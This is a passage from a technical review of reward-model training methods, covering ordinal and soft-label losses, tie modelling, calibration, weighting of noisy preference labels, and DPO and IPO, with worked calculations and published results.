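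The main comparison doesn't include the plain Bradley-Terry loss. In a separate test with one model and HelpSteer2, the plain loss misordered 433 RewardBench pairs, compared with 282 for the symmetric ordinal loss. The average score gap on misordered pairs fell from 3.83 to 0.50, which Afsharrad and colleagues take as evidence that the remaining errors are on ambiguous pairs. Some of this fall must come from the penalty on the thresholds, which keeps all the scores small. Dividing every score by seven would shrink the gaps about as much, but the model would be just as confident in its mistakes relative to its correct answers. A fairer comparison would first put both models' scores on the same scale.

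The ordinal model can also predict the grade itself. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, it gave the exact grade for 29.7% and came within one level for 72.5%. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to reward models already trained with the hand-set losses, and the best of these reached 16.1% and 48.7%. They conclude that the thresholds have to be learned during training. However, about a fifth of HelpSteer2 pairs have an average grade of zero, so always answering "no difference" would give the exact grade more often than any of the models trained with hand-set losses. One likely reason for these models' low accuracy is that the researchers fitted the thresholds to reward gaps on the training pairs, which can be much larger than gaps on new pairs. Thresholds fitted to held-out pairs might have done better.

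### Reading a grade as a share of the population

A soft label treats a grade as a statement about how many people would agree. If the label for a pair is p, the loss is

L = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

which has the same form as the average loss over annotators who disagree, so it is lowest at Δ = log(p / (1 − p)). *Beyond Binary Preferences* gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as typical values for four grades, from the strongest preference to the weakest. These correspond to target gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. Like ordinal regression, soft labels stop the gap from growing without limit, but the designer sets the targets. Label smoothing, a defence against wrong labels, uses the same formula with one value for every pair.

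*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) justifies soft labels on the condition that the average label annotators give a pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. Suppose 80% of people prefer it. If annotators can only answer "better" (1) or "worse" (0), 80% of them must say "better". If they can also answer "same" (0.5), the condition holds if 60% say "better" and 40% say "same", because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

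Since the loss is linear in the label, both scales give the same average loss and, with unlimited data, the same reward model. Finer grades help by making individual labels less random. In this example, the variance of a label falls from 0.16 with two options to 0.06 with three.

Liu and colleagues express this benefit through Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit noise. Calculating it means giving each training pair a random plus or minus sign, finding the model in the class whose losses on the pairs best match the signs, and averaging the strength of that match over many sets of signs. A lower value gives a tighter bound on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. Liu and colleagues prove that graded labels never have a higher complexity than binary ones when both satisfy the condition. This is because a random draw, such as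 a coin toss for each "same", can turn a graded label into a binary one, and this extra randomness can only make noise easier to fit. The theorem doesn't quantify the benefit.

Real annotators may not meet the condition. If everyone agrees that one response is slightly better, 100% of the population prefers it, but if every annotator gives it a soft label of 0.75, the average is 0.75. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. This asks annotators to predict other people's opinions rather than give their own. To support the condition, Liu and colleagues cite Francis Galton's report that 787 people's guesses of an ox's weight averaged within a pound of the truth. But those people were all trying to estimate the weight, and annotators don't usually try to estimate how many people would agree with them.

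The experiments used simulated annotators that meet the condition exactly. Liu and colleagues took the population's preference probabilities from a strong 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and used them to draw labels on scales with two, three or five levels. They trained two small language models on about 80,000 pairs, five times for each scale, and tested them on held-out pairs from the same collection and on RewardBench. The table gives average ranking accuracy in per cent.

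| Labels | Llama 1B, same collection | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, same collection | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 93.3 | 76.7 | 93.7 | 82.4 |
| Three levels | 93.6 | 80.2 | 93.8 | 85.8 |
| Five levels | 93.7 | 81.0 | 93.7 | 85.8 |
| Exact probability | 93.8 | 81.9 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

On familiar data, the differences are within the variation between runs, but on RewardBench, three levels beat two by about 3.5 points for both models, with standard deviations mostly below 1 point. Most of the improvement came from adding the option of a tie. Going from three levels to five added at most 0.8 points.

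The simulation probably overstates what human grades would achieve. The Skywork model topped the RewardBench leaderboard at the time, so finer labels passed on more of what it had learned to the smaller models. Human graders would also misjudge how strongly one response is preferred, and the simulated grades don't include such errors.

### Ties

A soft label of 0.5 pulls the reward gap towards zero but doesn't give the probability that someone will call a pair tied. Rao and Kupper's 1967 extension of the Bradley-Terry model does. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, apply it to language models. A tie parameter θ of at least 1 sets how readily people declare a tie:

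P(first preferred) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + θe^r₂)

P(second preferred) = e^r₂ / (θe^r₁ + e^r₂)

The remaining probability is that of a tie. With equal scores and θ = 2, each response wins with probability 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for a tie. With θ = 1, a tie has probability zero and the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

The probability of a win equals σ(Δ − log θ), so the model is an ordinal regression with three grades and thresholds at ±log θ. Allowing for ties also explains why the two probabilities in Llama 2's margin loss don't sum to 1. In a model with ties, the remainder is the probability of a tie, but the margin loss has no term for it.

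Many datasets force annotators to choose. If they pick at random whenever they see a tie, half the probability of a tie goes to each response. Liu, Ge and Zhu derive what a plain Bradley-Terry model then learns in place of the true gap Δ:

learned gap = Δ + log[ (2θ + (1 + θ²)e^−Δ) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^−Δ) ]

The added term always has the opposite sign to Δ, and its magnitude never exceeds log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)). With θ = 2, a true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.90. With θ = 5, a true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.58 and a true gap of 4 to 3.08. The order of the responses stays the same, so ranking accuracy needn't suffer. But rescaling the rewards for reinforcement learning cannot undo the distortion, because small gaps shrink by a larger proportion than big ones.

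To measure the bias, Liu, Ge and Zhu generated a random true reward function, simulated annotators' preferences, including ties, and trained two identical networks, one on forced choices with the plain loss and the other with a loss that models ties. The plain loss gave a larger average error in the reward gap, by 0.021 at θ = 2, 0.024 at θ = 5 and 0.035 at θ = 10. This difference grows with θ, as expected from the theory, but is far below the theoretical limits of 0.22, 0.96 and 1.62, possibly because the true gaps were small or because ordinary estimation error affected both networks about equally.

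There is less evidence from real text. Liu, Ge and Zhu had no human labels for ties, so they used two language models to find tied pairs among more than 160,000 in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Llama 3 found 847 and Qwen2 found 3,553, both far smaller shares than the 22% of HelpSteer2 pairs whose average grade rounds to zero. They then trained a small language model with standard DPO and with a version that models ties. The version that models ties won more often as the share of tied pairs in the training data rose. When Llama labelled the ties and Qwen judged the responses, that version won more than half the time once ties made up over a fifth of the data. The advantage was smaller with the roles reversed.

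Liu, Pan and colleagues argue that reward models don't need the tie model's extra parameter, because they only have to capture the general direction of preferences, not predict how often people will call a tie. They also argue that the tie model would be hard to extend to five grades, but this argument is weaker now that ordinal regression learns several thresholds together. They tested ties with soft labels of 0.5, keeping the number of training pairs at 32,768. Making a quarter of the pairs ties raised RewardBench accuracy from 76.6% to 76.7% for the Llama model and from 83.2% to 84.9% for Gemma, and higher shares gave no consistent gain. The predicted probabilities improved much more. Measured against the simulated population's preferences, the average loss fell from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma. Adding ties made the models less overconfident but had little effect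 on how they ranked responses.

### A distribution over quality for each response

The methods so far give each response a single score and treat the outcome of the comparison as uncertain. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead gives each response a probability distribution over quality ratings from 1 to 9. A language model reads the prompt and response, and its next-token probabilities for the digits 1 to 9, rescaled to sum to 1, form the distribution. The predicted preference probability is the chance that a rating drawn from the chosen response's distribution exceeds one drawn independently from the rejected response's distribution.

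Take a smaller scale from 1 to 3. If the chosen response has probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and the rejected one has 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the chosen response gets the higher rating with probability

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.6 × (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.57

The chosen response gets the higher rating with probability 0.57, the rejected response gets the higher rating with probability 0.13, and the ratings are equal with probability 0.30. Training maximises only the first probability, so it treats an equal rating as a failure to prefer the chosen response.

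Bradley-Terry is the special case of the continuous version of this model where the difference between the two ratings follows a logistic distribution with scale 1, centred on the reward gap. The general version can also represent weak cycles. If response A is equally likely to get a rating of 2, 4 or 9, B to get 1, 6 or 8, and C to get 3, 5 or 7, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. At test time, however, the model scores each response by its average rating, which is 5 for all three.

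The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on about 130,000 pairs. The 32-billion version averaged 74.2% across the benchmarks RewardBench, PPE (both parts) and RMB, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o, the best earlier model in their comparison. In an ablation that better isolates the effect of the training objective, replacing the new loss with Bradley-Terry on the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points on every benchmark.

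Preference pairs alone can't determine what a rating of 7 means. The researchers therefore added a second technique, region flooding tuning, which also requires each response to be labelled good, normal or bad. Training steers good responses towards ratings of 7 to 9, normal ones towards 4 to 6 and bad ones towards 1 to 3, while still rewarding a wider separation between the chosen and rejected response. This improved both PPE scores at every model size but lowered most of the RewardBench and RMB scores. The researchers attribute the drops to noise in the quality labels, most of which were assigned by an AI model with simple manual correction.

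Labelling role-playing conversations more carefully gave a clearer result. The table shows scores averaged over four measures of how well a 7-billion-parameter model picked out good and bad responses.

| Training method | Role-play data only | With general data added |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Distribution over ratings | 64.3 | 68.1 |
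| Distribution with region flooding tuning | 65.4 | 70.2 |

The distribution alone did barely better than Bradley-Terry with a margin. The quality labels improved results more, but these tests were in the same role-play domain as the training data.

### Whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that responses it gives an 80% chance of winning win 80% of the time. Researchers usually measure this with expected calibration error. They group similar predictions, take the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each group, and average these differences, giving larger groups more weight. If a model predicts 80% for a group of pairs but is right on 65% of them, that group has an error of 15 points.

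*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports an error of 26.7% for Qwen2.5-32B before training, 10.6% with the rating distribution and 5.2% with region flooding tuning. These figures concern whether a response is good, normal or bad, which a model learns directly from the quality labels. The comparison doesn't include a Bradley-Terry model, so it doesn't show that the distribution makes preference probabilities more accurate.

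Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested existing reward models on RewardBench 2, leaving out its Ties domain. They turned scores into probabilities with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two items. The probability that a response is the best of the four is e^r, where r is its score, divided by the sum of e^r over all four responses. For example, scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give the first response a 61% chance of being the best.

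Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but a model can rank responses well and still give unreliable probabilities. The link was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small error in these last two areas can make a whole response wrong, so the model's confidence is a weaker indicator of whether the response is correct.

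The test compares predictions with correct answers, not with how many people prefer each response. Passing it also doesn't show that the pairwise probabilities are right. Thies and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated about which response is best without being calibrated about every pair, or vice versa. Calibration also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged but raises a predicted preference of 75% to 90%, so margins, threshold penalties and longer training can change a model's calibration without changing its accuracy. Thies and colleagues leave open whether better-calibrated reward models produce better language models.

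## Weighting each pair by how far its label can be trusted

A recorded preference can be uncertain because people disagree or because the label is a mistake. A label from someone who prefers the less popular response is correct information about the population, but a label from someone who misread an answer or clicked the wrong button is not. Suppose 75% of the labels on a pair favour response A. If the other 25% are real preferences, the right reward gap is 1.10. If everyone prefers A and the other labels are mistakes, the gap should be much larger. The labels are identical in both cases, so any objective relies on an assumption about why the minority labels differ.

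### A fixed rate of random answers

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made such an assumption when they trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Half of all random answers are right by luck, so the predicted probability of the recorded preference becomes

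P = 0.9σ(Δ) + 0.05

In the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator's error rate falls towards zero as the difference in reward between the two responses grows, but Christiano and colleagues reasoned that people have a constant chance of error, even when the answer is obvious.

Label smoothing addresses the same problem by giving every pair the same soft label p, so the gap of an isolated pair settles at log(p / (1 − p)). A label of 0.9 caps the gap at log 9, or about 2.20, and a label of 0.99 caps it at about 4.60. The table shows how strongly each loss widens the gap, with negative numbers where training narrows it.

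| Reward gap | Plain Bradley-Terry | 10% random answers | Label smoothing, target 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.107 | 0.893 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.601 | 0.781 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.112 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.006 | −0.093 |

The random-answer assumption mainly affects pairs whose labels strongly contradict the model's ranking. At a gap of −5, a random answer explains the label much better than a true preference, so the gradient nearly disappears. The loss still falls slowly as the gap grows, so the assumption doesn't cap the gap as label smoothing does. However, label smoothing leaves a mislabelled pair at −5 with 90% of its gradient.

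The two methods also move the gap for disputed pairs in opposite directions. When 75% of labels favour A, assuming that some answers are random raises the gap from 1.10 to 1.25, because part of the dissent is treated as slips. Smoothing with a target of 0.9 lowers the gap to 0.85, which discounts the majority a second time, since the labels already record the disagreement.

Christiano and colleagues also trained an ensemble, a set of models for the same task, with each model trained on a different random sample of the comparisons. They asked people to label the clips on which the models' predictions varied most, although this made performance worse on some tasks. Later researchers used an ensemble to judge labels people had already given.

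### Ten reward models vote on each label

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, January 2024) looked for unreliable labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with its crowd workers only about 63% of the time. The team trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders, then calculated the mean and standard deviation of the ten reward gaps for each pair. The mean estimated the strength of the preference, and the standard deviation measured how much the models differed.

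One prompt asked for a singer's home address. The chosen response refused, and the rejected one supplied an address. The estimated preference strength was 9.16. Another prompt asked for help with a running routine, and both responses only asked what kind the user wanted, so the estimate was just 0.0027. About 25% of training pairs had a negative average, meaning the ensemble scored the rejected response higher even after training on the label.

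To check the estimates, the researchers had GPT-4 label the validation pairs. It agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest estimated strength, 54.4% of those near zero and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest.

They then divided the training set into ten equal groups by estimated strength and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two weakest groups did worse than guessing on the validation set. Reversing the labels in these groups greatly improved the results, but this adds little evidence beyond the original result. If every label in a training set is reversed, the same scores with their signs changed fit it equally well, so a model with 40% ranking accuracy should become one with about 60%.

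Models trained on the next two groups ranked about half the validation pairs correctly. For such ambiguous pairs, Wang, Zheng and colleagues proposed soft labels, which keep the model from fitting a large gap between two responses when the label is nearly random.

For the group with the strongest preferences, training loss fell quickly towards zero while validation loss rose, and a model trained on this group alone did not give the best result. The researchers suspected that the model was learning surface patterns. Soft labels also helped here, which makes sense because they cap the gap. An adaptive margin, which uses the estimated strength instead of Llama 2's fixed values, added little by itself but worked well with soft labels.

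The adaptive margin also affects suspect labels, because their estimated strength is negative. The printed formula puts the margin outside the sigmoid, where it would have no effect on training, so the calculations here use Llama 2's form. For a pair with a strength of −5.86, the loss is −log σ(Δ + 5.86). At a gap of −3, the gradient's magnitude is 0.05, compared with 0.95 for the plain loss, so the margin nearly removes the label's effect. If we add a soft label of 0.9 and the margin shifts both of its terms, the gap settles at −5.86 + 2.20 = −3.66. The model then learns to prefer the rejected response, much as if the label had been flipped.

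### Whether an ensemble can judge its own training data

All ten models learned from the same labels, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the agreement of ten independent judges. Changing the order of the data shows which predictions depend on that order, but does not expose an error that runs through the whole dataset.

If 80% of the labels in a group of similar pairs favour the longer response, a model that can't tell the pairs apart learns a gap of log 4, or 1.39, in favour of the longer response. The other 20% of pairs have a gap of −1.39, and every model in the ensemble flags them. Those labels may be mistakes, but they may also come from people who prefer brevity, or from careful annotators who noticed padding that the rest missed. Flipping them makes the labels unanimous, and nothing in the loss then stops the gap from growing.

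The comparison with GPT-4 partly guards against this circularity, because it used validation pairs whose labels the ensemble was not trained on. It shows that the estimates agree with another language model's judgement. However, GPT-4 may share some of the ensemble's preferences, and its disagreement with a label doesn't show whether the label is a mistake or a minority view.

The methods' results depended on who supplied the validation labels. The researchers compared the plain loss with an adaptive margin alone, flipped labels with and without the margin, and soft labels with the margin. On the original validation labels, the plain loss and the margin alone scored highest, peaking at around 4,500 training steps. On GPT-4's labels, and on the pairs where both sources agreed, these two fluctuated, while the three methods that corrected labels were more stable. Wang, Zheng and colleagues concluded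 that the plain loss and the margin alone had overfitted to noise in the original labels. That is plausible, but only the original labels came from people.

Reinforcement learning experiments gave some further support. The researchers trained language models with each reward model, without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The language model's distance from its starting point rose steadily with corrected labels, but rapidly and erratically late in training with the plain and margin reward models. GPT-4-turbo judged all the new methods clearly better than the plain loss on harmful prompts, but the improvement was smaller on 100 helpfulness prompts.

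### A reliability weight for every label

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, estimate the reliability of each label during training. Their method, RW-DPO, modifies DPO, in which the reward gap comes from the language model's own probabilities. Each pair has a weight w between 0 and 1, and the model's probability for the recorded label is

P = wσ(Δ) + (1 − w)σ(−Δ)

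With w = 1 this is the ordinary loss. With w = 0 the label counts as reversed, and with w = ½ the probability is ½ whatever the scores, so the pair has no effect. Christiano and colleagues' assumption is the special case where w = 0.95 for every label. Unlike a pair weight, w sits inside the logarithm. At equal scores, lowering w from 1 to 0.66 cuts the gradient to about a third.

Fitting the weights to the labels alone would fail. For one label, P is a straight line in w, so it is highest at w = 1 if the model agrees with the label and at w = 0 if it doesn't. Training would reverse every label that the model contradicts, and the reversed labels would then confirm the model's predictions. Luo and colleagues prevent this with a penalty on u = −log w:

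penalty = λu − u²/(2a) while u ≤ aλ, and aλ²/2 beyond that

The penalty is zero at full reliability and rises as reliability falls. Its initial slope is λ, so a label that the model only mildly contradicts keeps a weight of exactly 1. The slope then decreases until the penalty levels off. The penalty for completely reversing a label is therefore finite, and a strong enough contradiction can justify the reversal.

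RW-DPO first divides each reward gap by a robust estimate of the standard deviation of all gaps, because gaps grow during training and a fixed threshold would flag more and more pairs. In the language-model experiments, a label keeps full weight unless its scaled gap is below −0.85. The first update gives a weight of 0.91 at a scaled gap of −1, 0.66 at −2 and 0.60 at −3. Later updates lower these weights somewhat, but they stay above ½, so in these experiments the method discounts suspect labels without reversing them.

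### What one label can reveal

An intermediate weight such as 0.66 comes from the penalty, because a single label, whether for A or B, is compatible with any weight. Suppose the model correctly predicts that 80% of people prefer A, and each label on this pair matches the annotator's preference with probability w = 0.75. A label then favours A with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. Many labels on the pair would reveal the 65%, and we could solve for w if we already knew the 80%. Otherwise, we couldn't distinguish this case from perfectly reliable labels from a population split 65 to 35. Separating mistakes from disagreement requires information from other pairs or about individual annotators.

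Luo and colleagues also show how hard it is to decide between the two extremes, a correct label and a reversed one. Even if the true gap is known and both cases are equally likely beforehand, the best possible test errs with probability

1 / (1 + e^|Δ|)

The probability that a label is reversed is 27% for a reward gap of 1 and 12% for a gap of 2. Finding every reversed label among n pairs requires gaps of about log n, which is 9.9 for 20,000 pairs. Reversed labels are therefore hardest to find in close comparisons.

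A version of the method provably recovers the right preferences in a linear model, even if a constant share of labels is reversed, provided the first fit points in roughly the right direction. That condition can still hold when label errors are random, but it can fail when they are tied to a feature. If annotators often choose a longer answer by mistake, the first fit may reward length, and RW-DPO starting from there stays close to it. The ensemble has the same weakness. The proof also doesn't cover the settings used for the language model.

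### Experiments with deliberately reversed labels

In simulations with a linear model, Luo and colleagues reversed 10% to 40% of labels at random. The relative error in the learned parameters averaged 0.381 for RW-DPO and 0.632 for DPO. Most of this gain was in the scale of the scores, because the error in direction, which determines how a linear model ranks responses, was nearly the same for RW-DPO (0.378) and DPO (0.383). When the label errors depended on a feature, the direction error was 0.566 for RW-DPO and 0.591 for DPO, compared with 0.153 for a model trained on correct labels.

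The method did much better when the researchers reversed labels only on clear-cut pairs. It flagged 95% of the reversed labels and 0.8% of the correct ones, and the direction error fell from 0.150 to 0.092. The researchers tuned all the methods on clean validation data, which a developer with noisy labels may not have.

The language-model test used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs. A Skywork reward model compared the trained models' answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a DPO model trained on the original labels. The table gives win rates in per cent, averaged over three runs. cDPO is DPO with label smoothing, rDPO adjusts the loss for a known error rate, and PLC-DPO mixes each label with its reversal according to the model's reward gap.

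| Method | No labels reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Label smoothing did worse than no correction, even though it was given the true error rate. This fits the earlier calculation, in which smoothing reduced the influence of correctly ranked pairs but left mislabelled pairs with most of theirs.

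RW-DPO maintained its win rate as label errors increased, but probably not because it found the errors. It flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11–13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO did equally well even though it applied corrections to reversed and correct labels at the same rate. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been reversed, and both had slightly lower ranking accuracy on clean preferences. The benefit may come from limiting the influence of pairs whose labels the model strongly contradicts, whether or not those labels are wrong. These results are for random errors, which are easier to handle than errors that follow a pattern.

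### Choosing weights by their effect on a target test

Another approach ignores whether a label is true and gives a pair more weight if training on it improves performance on a chosen test. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, multiply each pair's Bradley-Terry loss by a pair weight v and adjust the weights to lower the loss on a small, trusted target set. A single training step of size η shows how this works. The derivative of the target loss with respect to the weight of pair i is

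−η · (gradient of the target loss) · (gradient of pair i's loss)

where the second dot is the dot product of two vectors. If the gradients point in similar directions, training on the pair also lowers the target loss, so the pair's weight goes up. Driss and colleagues compute this effect through longer stretches of training, typically 5–10% of a run, because single steps gave worse results. The method can give a correctly labelled pair about cookery a weight of zero if the target is mathematics.

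A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on 155,577 human preferences from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The target set contained 6,796 pairs about science, mathematics and coding, labelled by qualified annotators or by checks of mathematical correctness. On another 6,796 pairs not used to set the weights, weighting reduced the average loss from 0.6631 to 0.5572. Predicting 50% for every pair would give a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned little useful for these subjects. Part of the reduction could come from better-scaled scores instead of better rankings, since the loss depends on both.

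Weighting also helped when some labels came from unreliable sources. Mixing in votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users harmed the reward model, and weighting restored its performance in almost all the mixtures. In another test, the researchers combined 45,000 human labels with 110,000 from Gemini 3 Flash, which agreed with people 68% of the time. Training on this mixture unweighted did no better than training on the human labels alone, but adding weights gave the best result of all.

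Weights learned separately for each pair can't be applied to new pairs, so Driss and colleagues also learned a formula that computes the weight from a numerical representation of the prompt and responses. They fitted the formula with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, and it improved models of up to 7 billion parameters, even when they were trained on pairs not used to fit it.

In one experiment, the weights were chosen not to lower a Bradley-Terry loss but to make the reward model's average scores for different language models' responses match those models' ranking in human votes. Across nine tests on language models held out from training, the median rank correlation was 0.83 without weights, 0.88 with weights chosen for Bradley-Terry loss and 0.95 with weights chosen for the ranking. Training the reward model directly on the ranking objective did worse than training it on the plain Bradley-Terry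 loss.

Keeping the target and test pairs separate guards against memorising the target. Both sets came from the same sources, though, so the experiments on science, mathematics and coding show how the weighted model adapts to a known domain, but not how it performs on subjects that neither the training nor the target set represents well.

### Reversing correct labels to remove a bias

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) weights training pairs to reduce a reward model's preference for long, heavily formatted answers. RM-Bench measures this bias using correct and incorrect answers written in several styles. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, and the incorrect answer does in Hard comparisons.

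Their method estimates a susceptibility for each training pair, which is the effect that more weight on the pair would have on a benchmark loss. They sample many slightly altered versions of the trained model and compute

susceptibility = −Cov(benchmark loss, pair's loss − average training loss)

If the versions that fit a pair unusually well tend to do badly on the Hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should raise the Hard loss. The researchers then chose the changes they wanted in the benchmark losses, solved for the smallest change in the pair weights that should produce them, and retrained the model. One target was to raise the loss on Easy comparisons and lower it on Normal and Hard ones. A finer target specified 15 separate changes across five subject areas. The table gives ranking accuracy in per cent for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, averaged over five runs.

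| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three-part target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen-part target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The three-part target raised accuracy on Hard by 14.2 points and lowered it on Easy by 14.0. Removing a shortcut should have roughly this effect, since the shortcut gives the right answer on Easy comparisons. But part of the loss was real damage on harmless prompts that a model should answer, where Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 and made 27% of the weights negative. Resetting these weights to 1 reduced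 the drop from 44.1 points to 13.3 and preserved the gain on Hard.

With a negative weight, the ordinary loss would push the chosen score down harder the further it fell below the rejected score. Wang, Donoway and Murfet therefore swap the two responses and use the weight's absolute value, so the push fades once the model has learned the reversed preference. They swapped 5.3% of all pairs with the three-part target and 18.1% with the fifteen-part target. The procedure doesn't test whether the original labels of the swapped pairs were wrong, and many of those in the refusal pairs were probably right.

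The weights also improved Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 13.6 on a 27-billion one, but by only 2.8 on a Llama model. Estimating the weights took about 2,000 hours on high-end GPUs.

The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result, so its scores are weak evidence of generalisation. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, although they consulted it when choosing the targets. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points with the three-part target and by 4.3 points with the fifteen-part target, even though the fifteen-part target gave the better overall score on RM-Bench.

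## Weights set by the model's own ranking: DPO, IPO and KTO

The Bradley-Terry loss has its own weighting rule, the error weight, which gives the most weight to the pairs that the model ranks most wrongly. Comparing DPO, IPO and KTO makes it possible to examine this rule. All three train a language model directly on human judgements and can learn from much the same data, but they differ in how a record's influence depends on the model's current predictions.

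### The Bradley-Terry loss without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, merged RLHF's two stages, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the ideal solution of the second stage:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives response y, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities for that prompt sum to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

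r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the reward gap. Writing y₁ for the chosen response and y₀ for the rejected one,

Δ = β [ log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − log(π(y₀)/π_ref(y₀)) ]

DPO puts this gap into the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(Δ), and trains the language model directly to reduce that loss. The implicit reward is β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form can express any set of Bradley-Terry preferences.

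The reference model stays fixed during training, so the gradient is

∇L = −β(1 − σ(Δ)) · (∇log π(y₁) − ∇log π(y₀))

A training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the error weight scales both changes.

Training usually starts with the model equal to the reference, so every gap is zero and every pair has an error weight of 0.5, even when the reference model gives the rejected response a far higher probability. The error weight therefore depends on how far and in which direction training has moved the model on a pair, not on which response the model is more likely to write.

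Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default. At that value, a gap of 2 means that the odds of the chosen response have grown by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. In a 200-token response, raising each token's probability by only about 10% is enough to produce this change.

In the first tests of DPO, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for proximal policy optimisation (PPO). On news articles, which neither method had trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%. We can learn little about the error weight from these results, because PPO's reward model was trained with the same Bradley-Terry loss.

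### What happened without the error weight

Rafailov and colleagues claim that the error weight matters because the language model can degenerate without it. Their version without it was unlikelihood training, an older method that raises log π(y₁) and lowers log π(y₀). With equal emphasis on the two terms, its gradient is the same as DPO's except that a constant replaces the error weight.

The evidence for the claim is two sample outputs. When asked to summarise Reddit posts, the model trained with unlikelihood wrote a few words and then repeated "when" until the end. Rafailov and colleagues left this baseline out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its responses were generally meaningless, but they don't report how often it failed.

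The DPO paper tested unlikelihood training on an easier task, in which GPT-2-large continued film reviews and a classifier scored how positive the result was. The experiment used four strengths for the term that lowers the probability of the rejected response. DPO reached a higher reward than every other method at each distance from the reference model.

Removing the error weight makes well-ranked and badly ranked pairs count equally, and it also stops a pair's weight from shrinking as the model learns to rank it correctly. Since log π(y₀) can fall without limit, the loss has no minimum, and training keeps lowering the probability of the rejected response long after the order is right. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the meaningless text to this unconstrained minimisation. The samples therefore suggest that a pair's weight has to shrink at some point, which many weighting rules would achieve,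 but they don't show that misranked pairs should get the most weight.

### IPO and the target gap

Like any Bradley-Terry model, DPO widens the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards without limit when a pair's labels all agree. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that the penalty for moving away from the reference model then has no effect, so the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability whatever the value of β.

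Small samples make this common. If 80% of people prefer response A, three independent labels will all favour A about half the time. Azar and colleagues think that ordinary RLHF suffers less because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite and lets the KL penalty counteract them. DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model, although early stopping can partly replace it.

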